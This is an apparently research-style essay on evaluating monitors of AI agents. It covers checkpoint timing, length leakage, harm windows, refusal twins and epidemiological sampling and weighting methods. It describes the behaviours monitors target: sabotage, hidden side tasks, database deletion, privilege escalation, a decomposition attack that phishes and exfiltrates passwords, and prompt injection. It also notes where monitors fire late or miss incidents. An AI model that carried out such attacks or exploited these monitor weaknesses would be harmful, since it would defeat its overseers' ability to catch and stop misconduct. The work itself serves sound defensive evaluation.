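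Labeling all the safety work positive and all the other work benign would test whether a monitor can identify safety work, not whether it can detect deliberate failures. Suppose each item is a separate run and exactly six in every 100 safety runs contain a deliberate failure. On these labels, a monitor that detected every failure and gave all other runs the same low score would have an AUROC of only 0.53, while a monitor that only recognized the words "safety research" would have an AUROC of 1.0.

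## How much does a monitor's score depend on when it is read?

In tests on AI agents, reading the same kind of signal at a different point in the run has changed the AUROC by amounts from almost nothing to just under 0.3. Most of these tests concern ordinary failure, such as a coding agent that submits a broken patch. An agent that fails usually isn't hiding anything, so the change may be quite different for deception or sabotage.

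### Reading every run at 25%

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues came closest to a direct test by reading one failure predictor at two kinds of checkpoint. The predictor comes from *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026). It reduces each message in a transcript to an activity, such as searching or editing, and learns which activities usually follow which. A classifier then estimates the risk of failure from features such as how often the agent returns to each activity and how unusual its moves are. The original code was unavailable, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the predictor and checked it on complete coding runs, where it scored 0.806, close to the published 0.799.

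They then gave it only the beginning of each run:

| What the score uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The first 25% of each run | 0.630 |
| A fixed number of turns, similar to the number in the first 25% | 0.566 |
| A fixed number of tokens | 0.571 |
| Only the run's final length | 0.614 |

The 25% mark is outcome-anchored, like the first half of a run, because its position depends on the run's final length. It falls after turn 10 in a 40-turn run and after turn 4 in a 16-turn run. At turn 4, a live monitor has no way to distinguish these two runs, but in the test the length of the excerpt reveals the final length, because every excerpt is a quarter as long as its run.

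A program that only counted the turns in each excerpt would rank the runs by final length, apart from rounding, so it would score about 0.614 at both the 25% and 50% marks. At a fixed turn, every excerpt has the same number of turns, so the program would score 0.5.

At the 25% mark, the real predictor did only 0.016 better than this counter would have. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues conclude that leaked length explains much of the 25% mark's advantage over the fixed checkpoints. This seems right, especially since the fixed-turn and fixed-token scores are so close. But the result covers only one predictor on one set of coding runs. They also don't say whether these scores compare runs across different tasks or only attempts at the same task, so the four figures are best compared with one another.

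Cho and colleagues, who also used percentages, report that halfway through a run their predictor reaches 92% of its AUROC on complete runs. They argue that it doesn't just measure length, because on complete runs it scored 0.790 and length alone scored 0.659. That is a good argument for complete runs. At the 25% mark, however, the predictor's AUROC was 0.66, about what a turn counter would get there. The two figures come from different analyses, so the near tie may be a coincidence, but it's unclear whether the predictor had picked up anything besides length by then.

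A percentage of run length does no harm if it is only used afterward to describe when an alarm fired. Cho and colleagues also built a simple alarm that looks for repetitive behavior and fires, on average, 32% of the way through a run. It could work live because its rules don't depend on when the run ends. But its precision is weak, since 85.9% of the runs it flagged failed, compared with 84.3% of all runs.

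*CatchBench* (2026) also places its checkpoints at percentages of each run's final length. In one of its datasets, four models each attempted 165 tasks. The strongest detector scored 0.81 at 25% and 0.82 at the end. Another detector, which processes each run strictly as it unfolds, rose from 0.36 to 0.65. A score that barely changes, like the first, can mean that signs of failure appear early, or that the detector responds to something that stays the same throughout a run, such as task difficulty.

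### Hard tasks and failing runs

Task difficulty can dominate an AUROC. A pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful run, whatever the task. A within-task AUROC compares only attempts at the same task by the same model. If w is the share of failure-success pairs that come from the same task and model, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC across the remaining pairs

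In the largest dataset that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, three Llama models attempted 3,591 coding tasks in 80,036 runs. For this dataset, w is 0.00025, or one pair in 4,000. If a predictor ranked all attempts at the same task backward instead of perfectly, its pooled AUROC would fall by only 0.00025.

| Turns read | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
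| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None (past failure rate only) | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor in the last row has by far the highest pooled score, even though it ignores the current run, like the predictor in the earlier example of an easy and a hard task. Differences in task difficulty can also raise the pooled score of a predictor with no record of past attempts. On a second dataset, the released *EarlyEval* predictor reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, while its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.5.

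Reading later did help in the Llama runs. Survivor selection doesn't explain all of the rise, since the within-task AUROC also rose among runs that reached turn ten. Waiting made no difference in the second dataset, 67,074 runs by a single stronger model, where the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20. The pooled AUROC was at least 0.66 throughout, so anyone looking only at that figure would have thought the predictor worked from turn 2.

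The agent's strength may explain the contrast. Across 17 models in a third dataset, failures were easier to predict in weaker agents. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Models also differ in other ways, so this is only an association, but it is a reason to be careful with timing results from older agents.

To estimate how accurate an early monitor must be to be useful, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with simulated monitors of known accuracy. These monitors stopped unpromising attempts after five turns to free computing time for other tasks. On one dataset, stopping attempts increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 or 0.93, depending on the budget. The real early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. A misbehavior monitor needs a different calculation,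 because preventing one deleted database may be worth many needless interruptions.

Difficulty could mislead the evaluator of a misbehavior monitor in much the same way. If the runs with sabotage involve databases and the benign runs involve spreadsheets, a monitor can score well from the first step by recognizing databases.

### Confidence before and after the answer

Timing also made a large difference in *Last Step Matters*. Five models searched the web to answer difficult questions, making eight attempts at each and stating their confidence at every step. Confidence at the end of the run distinguished wrong answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85 over 15 combinations of model and question set, but the mean was no higher than 0.60 halfway through. Four measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words did no better, and even 90% of the way through the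 run, every measure was below 0.70.

Suppose an operator flags a run as failing when the confidence is below 80%. Halfway through the run, 68% of flagged runs go on to fail, hardly more than the 62% of all runs that fail. At the end, 95% of flagged runs are failures, but the rule flags only 46% of all failures.

These checkpoints, too, are percentages of the final length, and the analysis leaves out runs of fewer than 11 steps. Length probably leaks less here than it did for the activity-based predictor, because a single statement of confidence doesn't include a step count. It could still leak through measures that build up over a run, such as the lowest confidence so far. Using that measure raised the halfway score from 0.60 to 0.62, but a longer run has more chances to produce a low value, so some of the gain may come from length.

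The researchers attribute the weak early signal to agents changing search direction during a run. On one question set, 87% of runs contained at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a search it is about to abandon has little to do with whether its final answer will be right. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change of direction, and had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The explanation is plausible, but a live monitor couldn't wait for the last change, because nobody knows during a run whether the agent will change direction again.

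Early confidence was more useful in command-line tasks. Three models attempted 89 of them, and the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and from 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The researchers suggest that this is because commands change files, so an early mistake limits what the agent can do later, while a fruitless web search does no lasting damage.

Other evidence also suggests that failed coding runs go wrong early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the step at which the agent lost the task in each of 47 such runs. The median step came 28% of the way through the run. That would leave a monitor plenty of time to notice, but in seven of the runs the agent gave no explicit sign of failure after its first edit.

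A score from the end of a run can still be useful when failure only means a wrong answer. In *Last Step Matters*, restarting finished runs that ended with low confidence gave more correct answers than interrupting runs partway, for a similar number of steps. But restarting a run doesn't undo damage such as a deleted database.

### Alarms that come too soon

If misbehavior does lasting damage, the evaluator has to check when each alarm came. Felicia and colleagues do this with the Early Intervention Rate. They take all positive runs in which the monitor raised an alarm and ask in what share of them the first alarm came at the first rogue step or up to three steps later. If r is the first rogue step and d is the step of the first alarm, the rate is

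(detected positive runs with r ≤ d ≤ r + 3) / (all detected positive runs)

An alarm before the first rogue step earns no credit.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Early Intervention Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| 23 categories of behavioral rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 |
| Text patterns, with unclear steps sent to a language model | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 |
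| Language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |

Alarms at random steps would have had a rate of 0.24. The text-pattern monitor therefore timed its alarms no better than chance, even though it flagged 86% of the positive runs. The language model's median alarm came at the first rogue step. The rate covers only the positive runs that a monitor flagged. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all positive runs with a timely alarm, which was about 20% for the text-pattern monitor and about 85% for the language model.

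Only the first alarm counts, so random timing is hard to separate from a high false-positive rate, although Felicia and colleagues consider random timing the worse fault. Suppose two monitors recognize every incident, and the incident always comes at step 11. One monitor also raises a false alarm on 10% of ordinary steps and the other on 1%. If steps are independent, the first monitor reaches step 11 without a false alarm in 35% of runs, and the second in 90%. Their Early Intervention Rates would be 0.35 and 0.90, although they are equally good at recognizing the incident. A difference in false-positive rates could account for much of the gap between 0.23 and 0.89. In practice, a reviewer might dismiss the false alarm and let the run continue, and then the later, correct alarm would still be useful.

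The language model's rate also varied with the type of misbehavior. It was 1.00 for destructive actions, such as deleting a database, but 0.72 for privilege escalation, in which an agent gives itself access it shouldn't have. Each type had only about 18 positive runs. Language models wrote all the runs, following patterns from real incidents, so the first rogue step is easier to identify than it would be in the messier logs of a working agent.

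A monitor can also learn to raise alarms too early. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, trained failure predictors on runs of agents that use websites. They tried labeling every step of a failed run as a step toward failure, and labeling only the steps from the first critical error that the agent never corrected onward. At an alarm threshold of 0.5, predictors trained on the first kind of label would have stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs before they finished, compared with about 28% for the second kind.

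This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of better labels. Marking every step of a failed run as positive raises the share of positive examples, which tends to push up all of a predictor's risk scores, so more runs cross a fixed threshold of 0.5. A fairer comparison would use thresholds at which both versions catch the same share of failures. There is still a good reason to prefer the second kind of label. The early steps of a failed run often look just like those of a successful one, so marking every step of the failed run as positive gives the same behavior opposite labels.

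Pan and colleagues also tested how many failures their predictors could catch in time, counting an alarm only if it came at or after the key failure step and before the run ended. The monitor caught about 44% of failures when it was allowed to stop 20% of successful runs by mistake, and 23% to 24% when it was allowed to stop 5%. These figures are slightly optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same runs.

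### The harm window

Timing matters differently for misuse because the harm may build up over many requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 transcripts covering two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it.

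One decomposition attack is 72 messages long. The agent drafts an email asking a company's employees for their passwords and starts to send it at message 25. It receives passwords and logs in. At message 67 it says it will send the stolen data to the attacker, and the next message contains the tool call that does so.

Pramod and colleagues call messages 25 to 68 the harm window. It starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets interval credit for a run if its first alarm falls inside the window. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late.

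They set thresholds so that a monitor flagged at most 10% of benign runs. These are results for five of the monitors on decomposition attacks, all using the same language model:

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Recall | Interval credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 |
| The full history, judging the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 |
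| The full history, judging the agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 |
| Quotes that a first model picks from the history | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 |
| Only the messages from the user and the tools | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.136 |

Most monitors had recall between 0.78 and 0.96, but their interval credit was between 0.14 and 0.50. The monitor with the highest AUROC and recall had one of the lowest interval credits, so a developer's choice of monitor would depend on which metric they used.

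Almost all of the lost credit came from early alarms. These seem more informative than the random alarms of the 847 text patterns, which flagged 78% of benign runs. The monitors flagged at most 10% of benign runs and, in most cases, over 90% of harmful ones, so even an early alarm is good evidence that a run is harmful. When Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early alarms, only one came before any harmful content had appeared. Many of the others fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Alarms at those steps might be useful to someone who wants to stop an attack as soon as possible.

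Interval credit is also strict about small differences in timing. The monitor that judges the intent behind the tasks often fired on the user's request, one message before the agent agreed to it, which was too early to count. Allowing alarms up to four messages before the window raised the credit of five monitors by 0.14 to 0.27 without changing their ranking. The start of the window is also uncertain because language models chose it. When two different models labeled the same 40 runs, they picked the same message in 67.5% of them.

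Pramod and colleagues also picked each monitor's best threshold on the same runs they used for the results, which makes the interval credit look better than it should. Choosing the threshold on separate runs lowered the credit by about 0.12 on average for the language model in the table.

Timing mattered much less for prompt injection. The monitor that judges the agent's current action had a recall of 0.997 and an interval credit of 0.949. The hidden instruction arrives in a single message and the agent soon acts on it, so there is little earlier behavior to set off an alarm. The typical harm window was two messages long, compared with ten for decomposition attacks.

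### Refusal twins

The prompt injection results also show how much a monitor's score can depend on the benign runs. In the benign version of each attack, the agent reads the same hidden instruction but ignores it and finishes the user's task. The monitor that judges the intent behind the tasks had the highest AUROC in the table, but its AUROC dropped to 0.52 here because the malicious text appears in both versions. The monitor that judges the agent's current action scored 0.985.

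Pramod and colleagues built a similar comparison for decomposition attacks. They made three "refusal twins" of each of 548 harmful runs. Each twin is identical to the harmful run until the agent refuses to go on. In one twin, the refusal replaces the agent's first harmful commitment. In another, it replaces the commitment to the overall goal, and in the third it comes at a random point between the two.

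Up to the refusal, a monitor can't distinguish the two runs by topic, wording or number of messages. If the agent refuses at the first harmful step, it has done nothing wrong, so Pramod and colleagues count any alarm on that run as false. The monitors that judge actions separated these twins from the harmful runs with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the language model. But with most language models, they also flagged 28% to 48% of the twins, although they were meant to flag at most 10% of benign runs. The monitor that judges intent often gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10.

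The AUROC may somewhat overstate the monitors' performance. If it uses the highest score in each run, as in the main results, a harmful run has more chances of a high score because it continues after the point where its twin refuses. Comparing scores only at the message where the two runs diverge would remove that advantage.

Whether an alarm on a refusal is a mistake depends on what the monitor is for. A company looking for customers who attempt fraud might want to see these runs, but a monitor that interrupts agents would be stopping one that had just behaved well.

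All these transcripts are synthetic, because a single language model wrote the agent's side of every run and made up every tool result. The agent is also open about what it is doing. It carries out somebody else's harmful plan and has no reason to hide its actions from a monitor, whereas a deceptive agent might hide them.

### What is missing for deception and sabotage

No published study appears to have scored a deception or sabotage monitor on the same runs using both windows that end at the incident and windows a live monitor could find. The size of the inflation for such monitors is therefore unknown.

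*Telling FIBS* comes closest to answering this question, because its probes score every tool call in runs with and without a hidden side task. Its best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in the main test, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The windows are fair, but the average doesn't show how quickly the probe reacts. Every step after the sabotage begins counts as positive, and once the agent has done something the user didn't ask for, the true answer to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" remains yes for the rest of the run.

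For example, if an agent deletes a database at step 31 of a 40-step run and every step from the deletion onward counts as positive, there are ten positive steps. A probe that missed steps 31 and 32 but flagged the other eight would catch 80% of them, though its first alarm would come two steps after the deletion. Reporting the score separately for the first step of sabotage would show whether a probe has this delay.

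On a second set of tasks, the general question caused false alarms in long runs. The researchers knew that some of the agents had been given a hidden side task, so they asked instead whether the agent had worked toward one, and the best probe then scored 0.980. A developer watching an agent in ordinary use would have to choose the question without knowing what kind of misbehavior to expect.

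## How should positive and benign runs be sampled?

Suppose a developer has logs of 100,000 agent runs, and 50 of them contain an incident. Testing a monitor on those 50 positive runs and a few thousand others would give almost as much information as testing it on every run. It would also take far less compute, which matters if the monitor is a language model that reads long transcripts. Epidemiologists call this case-control sampling. The cases are the people with the disease, or here the positive runs, and the controls are the people or runs chosen for comparison.

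Choosing runs by their outcome distorts a score only if the controls differ from the runs that produced the incidents, or if the controls are read at a different kind of moment.

### Runs that could have become cases

Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*, call their main condition the study base principle, which requires cases and controls to come from the same base. A person belongs to that base only while the study would count them as a case if they fell ill. In their example, an infertile man becomes a case only if he is trying to have children and sees a doctor about it, so the controls should be men who would also have sought help if they were infertile. Otherwise the study may mistake something associated with seeing doctors for a cause of infertility.

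A developer who learns of incidents from users' complaints has the same problem. If nobody is watching when an agent deletes a table overnight, there may never be a complaint, so unattended runs rarely become cases. If the controls include many unattended runs, a monitor could score well just by detecting that a user is present. The evaluator should therefore draw the controls from attended runs, and the score then applies only to attended runs.

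An exclusion rule does no harm if it applies to both groups. Wacholder and colleagues criticize a study that excluded potential controls who had moved since the matched case's diagnosis, but did not apply the same rule to cases. An evaluator who discards benign runs that crashed, but keeps every run with an incident, makes the same mistake.

### Risk-set sampling

A nested case-control study draws its cases and controls from a complete list of known size, such as all the runs in a log. The usual way to pick the controls is risk-set sampling. Richardson (2004), in *An incidence density sampling program for nested case-control analyses*, explains that unbiased estimates of relative risk require each case's controls to come from the people still at risk when that case occurred. For agent logs, the procedure would be:

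1. List every run with its last step and the step of its first incident, if it has one.
2. For an incident at step t, find all the other runs that reached step t and had no incident up to and including that step. These runs are the risk set.
3. Draw a fixed number of controls from the risk set at random, and record how many runs were in it.
4. Give the monitor each chosen run up to step t, including the action the agent proposes there but not its result.
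5. Repeat this for every incident.

The table applies the rule to five runs with three incidents, at steps 6, 31 and 36.

| Run | Last step | First incident | Control for step 6? | Control for step 31? | Control for step 36? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 31 | Yes | This is the case | No |
| B | 12 | None | Yes | No | No |
| C | 40 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 36 | 36 | Yes | Yes | This is the case |
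| E | 6 | 6 | This is the case | No | No |

Run D can be a control for the incident at step 31 even though it goes wrong five steps later. Leaving it out would use knowledge nobody had at step 31. Partlett, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis*, kept such controls when they studied whether the type of milk affects a dangerous bowel disease in premature babies. For each of 35 babies with the disease, they chose four similar babies who were still free of it at the same age. Eight of these 140 controls developed the disease later, but they kept them because excluding future cases can bias the result.

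Whether an alarm at step 31 of run D is correct depends on the monitor's task. If the monitor is supposed to block harmful actions, the alarm is false. If it is supposed to warn of an incident within the next ten steps, the alarm is correct, and the evaluator should label run D positive at that step.

Risk-set sampling removes several of the clues that give away the label. All the excerpts for one incident have the same length, none contains the aftermath, and few controls end in a closing report, because most of those runs are still going at that step. But the positive excerpts still end at the incident, so the comparison shows whether a monitor can tell a harmful action from what other agents do at the same step, and provides little evidence about early warning.

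### Case-cohort sampling

In case-cohort sampling, the evaluator draws a random sample of all the runs without looking at the labels, then adds every positive run that the sample missed. A 5% sample of the 100,000 runs would contain 5,000 runs, including two or three of the 50 incidents on average, and the evaluator would add the other 47 or 48. *A case-cohort longitudinal study for the analysis of microbial associations and viruses* used this design to investigate the causes of celiac disease, starting with a random sample of 600 of 6,555 children. Cases in the random sample served as controls while they were still at risk.

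In a nested case-control study, each control is matched to one case. *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies* points out that this can be inefficient, because the same person could also be compared with cases that occur at other times. In case-cohort sampling, one random sample of runs can be compared with every incident, including other kinds of misbehavior. A developer could use the same 5,000 runs to test a sabotage monitor this month and a data theft monitor next month. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, also recommend case-cohort sampling when a competing event often prevents the outcome, as finishing the task can in agent runs.

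If the monitor reads each benign run in the random sample from start to finish, the share it flags directly estimates the run-level false-positive rate. But random sampling doesn't determine when in each run to compare scores. An evaluator who takes each positive run's score at the incident and each benign run's score at the end is again comparing incidents with quiet closing summaries. Late incidents may also have few controls. If only 1% of runs reach step 200, the sample contains about 50 runs to compare with an incident at that step.

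### Pretend incident times and random lags

Onset matching needs only a set of benign runs and a list of real incident steps from which to draw a pretend incident step for each benign run. Lao and colleagues describe a study of contraceptives and blood clots that used dates in the same way. The researchers assigned each woman without a clot the diagnosis date of her matched patient, then looked at her prescriptions over the year before that date.

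If a 12-step benign run draws step 31 as its pretend incident time, the evaluator can redraw until the step fits, but the pretend times will then be earlier on average than the real ones. Discarding the run instead leaves only long runs as controls. It is better to take the incident step first and then find a run that lasted at least that long, as risk-set sampling does.

Neither method moves the positive windows away from the incident. Yuan and colleagues suggest randomized lookback for that purpose. For each case, the researcher draws the lag at random instead of fixing it. This samples the whole approach to the event evenly if

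maximum lag + window length > length of the build-up

For example, if an agent starts preparing 30 steps before it deletes a database and the windows are ten steps long, the maximum lag has to be more than 20 steps.

An evaluator seldom knows how long the build-up lasts. A very large maximum lag satisfies the condition but adds windows from before anything had started to go wrong. These windows lower the average AUROC even though the monitor hasn't changed, so readers need to know the range of lags.

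An incident at step 12, for example, happens too early to have a window that ends 20 steps before it. Dropping such incidents would hide how well the monitor performs on agents that misbehave quickly. Using only the lags that fit keeps them in the test, but their windows will then be closer to the incident than those of later incidents.

Controls have to be selected at the step where the observation window ends. If an incident occurs at step 31 and the lag is 14 steps, the window ends at step 17, and the controls should be runs that were still going and free of incidents at step 17. Requiring controls to last until step 31 would exclude runs that finished in between, which a live monitor would also have had to score.

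Yuan and colleagues also suggest drawing several windows from each case. With stored transcripts, an evaluator can simply score them all.

### A run as its own control

Another option is to compare the steps just before an incident with earlier steps of the same run, which epidemiologists call a case-crossover design. This controls for everything that stays the same throughout a run, such as the task, the user, the underlying model and its instructions. If all the sabotage happened in database tasks, recognizing databases would not improve a monitor's score, because the earlier steps involve the database too.

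Anything that changes with time can still bias the comparison. The incident always comes after the steps it is compared with, so a program that returned the step number as its suspicion score would get a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Lao and colleagues give a medical example. A study compared patients' use of blood thinners in the month before a brain hemorrhage with their use in each of the 11 months before that. The odds ratio was 2.90, but use of these drugs had been increasing over the study period. When the researchers used patients who had no hemorrhage to correct for this trend, the ratio fell to 1.98 and was no longer statistically significant.

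The same correction works for transcripts. Suppose a monitor's mean score rises by 1.5 between steps 11 and 31 in runs with an incident at step 31, and by 1.0 over the same steps in runs that are still free of incidents. Only 0.5 of the rise can then be related to the incident. Lao and colleagues report that people who become cases later can give a better estimate of the trend than people who never do, so runs like D would be especially useful. Refusal twins avoid the trend in another way, because each twin shares the harmful run's history up to the same step.

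A self-controlled comparison can also underrate a good monitor. If a probe detects a hidden instruction equally well from the first step to the last, its AUROC within a run is 0.5, even though it distinguishes sabotaging agents from honest ones. Because the comparison contains no benign runs, it also can't measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

### Collecting first and scoring blind

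Researchers who develop blood tests for cancer have had a similar sampling problem. If the patients' blood comes from a treatment center and the healthy people's from a donation center, the two sets can differ in storage, stress and medication, and a test may pick up those differences instead of the cancer. The PRoBE design (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation), proposed in 2008, is meant to prevent this.

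In a PRoBE study, researchers first define the population the test is meant for, then enroll a group from it and store everyone's blood before anybody knows who will fall ill. Once the outcomes are known, they pick cases and controls at random from this group, and the laboratory tests the stored samples without knowing which came from cases. The researchers also decide in advance which test to evaluate and how well it must perform. For ovarian cancer screening, for example, they might require it to find at least 20% of cancers a year before diagnosis while flagging no more than 2% of healthy women.

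Stored transcripts suit this design well, because a monitor can score a run months later exactly as it would have on the day. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the deployment where the monitor will work, and log every run there in the same way, with everything the monitor needs to read.
2. When the collection period is over, look for incidents in all the runs by a method that doesn't use the monitor's scores.
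3. Draw positive and benign runs at random, and record the share of each that enters the sample.
4. Fix the monitor's prompt or weights and the rule for setting its threshold.
5. Remove labels and investigators' notes, mix the runs, and have the monitor score them. Only then match the scores to the labels.

Logging positive and benign runs the same way matters because people treat known incidents differently. Investigators may have kept the complete transcript of an incident, while the logging system cut long tool outputs from ordinary runs to save space. This difference would violate Wacholder and colleagues' principle of comparable accuracy, which requires equally accurate information about cases and controls.

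Blinding is useful even when the monitor is a program, because a file name or a line such as "session ended by security team" can reveal the label to a language model. People who know the labels can also introduce bias, for example by rerunning the monitor after a technical error only when it has missed an incident.

Careful sampling can't undo the effect of a monitor that was already in use. If the old monitor stopped agents before they did harm, those runs contain no incident, and the new monitor's recall is measured only on incidents the old one failed to stop. Prostate cancer researchers face this problem in the United States, where a standard blood test is so common that they can no longer evaluate a new marker on its own.

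### Recovering real-world rates

Sampling changes the proportion of positive runs, so precision in the sample is not precision in use. If the sample contains all the positive runs and a random fraction f of the benign ones, the real precision is

a / (a + b/f)

where a is the number of positive runs flagged and b is the number of benign runs flagged in the sample. Each sampled benign run stands for 1/f runs in the log, and this number is its weight.

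Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a run-level false-positive rate of 1%. In the log of 100,000 runs, it flags 45 of the 50 positive runs and about 1,000 of the 99,950 benign ones.

| Runs scored | Positive runs flagged | Benign runs flagged | Weight of a benign run | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 45 | 999.5 | 1 | 4.3% |
| 50 positive and 50 benign, unweighted | 45 | 0.5 | 1 | 98.9% |
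| 50 positive and 5,000 benign, unweighted | 45 | 50 | 1 | 47.4% |
| 50 positive and 5,000 benign, weighted | 45 | 50 | 19.99 | 4.3% |

*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) checked the method on 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, 289 of whom had one. A blood test had a precision of 30% in the whole group, but it would have appeared to be about 60% in balanced samples of 289 patients with a clot and 289 without. Giving each patient without a clot a weight of 3.48 brought the typical precision over 100 samples back to 30%.

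Weighting corrects the bias but can't make up for a small sample. With only 50 benign runs, there is a 60% chance that the monitor flags none of them, which makes the weighted precision 100%. If it flags one, the estimate is 2.2%. With 5,000 benign runs, chance variation in false alarms would usually leave the estimate between about 3.4% and 5.9%.

Epidemiologists often stop at four controls per case, because more add little precision to an estimate of relative risk. Partlett and colleagues mention an exception when fewer than 10% of controls have the exposure, and a usable monitor raises false alarms on well under 10% of benign runs. Four controls for each of the 50 incidents would be 200 benign runs, which would yield about two false alarms. Adding benign runs does not make the recall estimate more precise. With 45 of 50 incidents detected, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about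 79% to 96%.

After risk-set sampling, the weights differ from run to run, because a long run is eligible for more incidents than a short one. If the evaluator draws m controls per incident and the risk set for incident j contains n_j runs, the probability that a given benign run enters the sample is

1 − ∏(1 − m/n_j)

The product covers every incident the run was eligible for, and the run's weight is one divided by its probability of selection. Suppose m is 4 and every risk set contains 10,000 runs. A ten-step run that was eligible for five incidents has a 0.2% chance of selection and a weight of about 500. A 60-step run that was eligible for all 50 incidents has a 2% chance and a weight of about 50.

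Ignoring the weights would overstate the false alarm rate. Suppose benign runs are split equally between the two lengths and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step. It then flags 27% of all benign runs, but 42% of those in the unweighted sample, where long runs are ten times as likely to appear as short ones.

Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues measured this kind of bias with a model that predicts breast cancer. In 4,377 women, of whom 163 developed the disease within ten years, the model had a C-index of 0.65. The C-index is a version of the AUROC that accounts for when events happen. In risk-set samples with one control per case, the C-index was 0.61 without weights and 0.65 with them. They advise keeping one record per person, and using the case record if someone was both a control and a case.

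All of this requires knowing how many runs the sample came from. If the incidents come from published reports and the benign runs from a developer's own logs, there is no such number, and precision can't be estimated, as Biesheuvel and colleagues explain. An evaluator can still calculate it for an assumed base rate, but the result is only as accurate as the assumption. Reps and colleagues describe nested case-control and case-cohort studies as cohort studies that leave out some of the people without the outcome, which is why both can recover the rates of the full group.

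### When matching removes the signal

Evaluators may want to choose benign runs that resemble the positive ones in task or length, so that a monitor can't score well on superficial differences. But matching can also remove differences that are real evidence of misbehavior. If agents misbehave more often when they have access to a production database, a live monitor should rate those runs as riskier. It gets no credit for doing so in a test that pairs every database incident with a benign database run. Epidemiologists call this overmatching, and matching on age had a similar effect in the dementia study.

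Partlett and colleagues avoided one instance of this problem. They studied babies from a trial that had assigned them to early or late milk feeding. Within two weeks, 44% of the early group had received something other than breast milk, compared with 23% of the late group. Matching on the assigned group would have made cases and controls more alike in the factor under study, so they adjusted for the assigned group separately. Matching agent runs on their instructions could have a similar effect if the instructions strongly influence what the monitor reads.

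Matching on length should use only the steps so far, as risk-set sampling does, and not the final total.

Matching can also change the measured false-positive rate. Suppose 10% of benign runs involve a database, and the monitor flags 5% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.95%. If every incident involves a database and the evaluator matches controls on database use, every control will involve a database too, and the measured rate will be 5%. Weighting the controls cannot recover the overall rate, because benign runs without a database had no chance of entering the sample.

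If every kind of benign run has some chance of selection, weights can help correct for the sampling. In the breast cancer study, adding genetic data to the model raised the C-index by 0.10 in the full group. In samples matched on the other risk factors, the measured gain was only 0.04 without weights but 0.10 with them. The matching was coarse, with six categories, and Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues note that other studies found bias under finer matching even after weighting.

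Matching makes sense when the question is about similar runs, for example whether a monitor can tell a harmful database command from a harmless one.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

Every patient in the study of leg clots had an ultrasound scan, so the researchers knew who belonged in which group. Nobody examines 100,000 transcripts that thoroughly. Suppose the log contains 50 known incidents and another 50 unnoticed ones mixed in with the benign runs.

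The error in the test results depends on which incidents the monitor finds. In a test with 100 incidents, 50 known and 50 mislabeled as benign, a monitor that relies on visible damage might flag 45 of the known incidents but only 5 of the others. Its real recall would be 50%, but its measured recall would be 90%. The test could also understate a better monitor's performance. If a monitor flags 45 incidents in each group and only ten truly benign runs, 90 of its 100 alarms are correct, but its measured precision would be 45% because the mislabeled incidents count as false alarms.

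Evaluators can correct the second error by having people read the supposedly benign runs that the monitor flagged. Reading only those runs does not correct the first error, because the incidents the monitor missed stay hidden. Biesheuvel and colleagues describe the medical counterpart, partial verification bias, which arises when doctors use earlier results to choose which patients get the decisive test.

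Finding the missed incidents requires reading runs on which the monitor raised no alarm. Reading them at random is slow. Among 1,000 runs with no known incident, readers would find one unnoticed incident about half the time at best. They could read more of the runs that look suspicious for another reason, such as an error log or an alarm from a different monitor, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight each run to account for its chance of being read. An incident that left no trace in those signals would still be found only in the random sample.

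## What would a target trial of a monitor look like?

A monitor's accuracy is how well its score ranks or predicts incidents in runs that nobody interrupts. Once a developer lets alarms pause the agent, the monitor's benefit also matters, meaning how many incidents the alarms prevent. Benefit is causal because it compares what happens when an alarm leads to a pause with what would have happened in the same runs without the pause.

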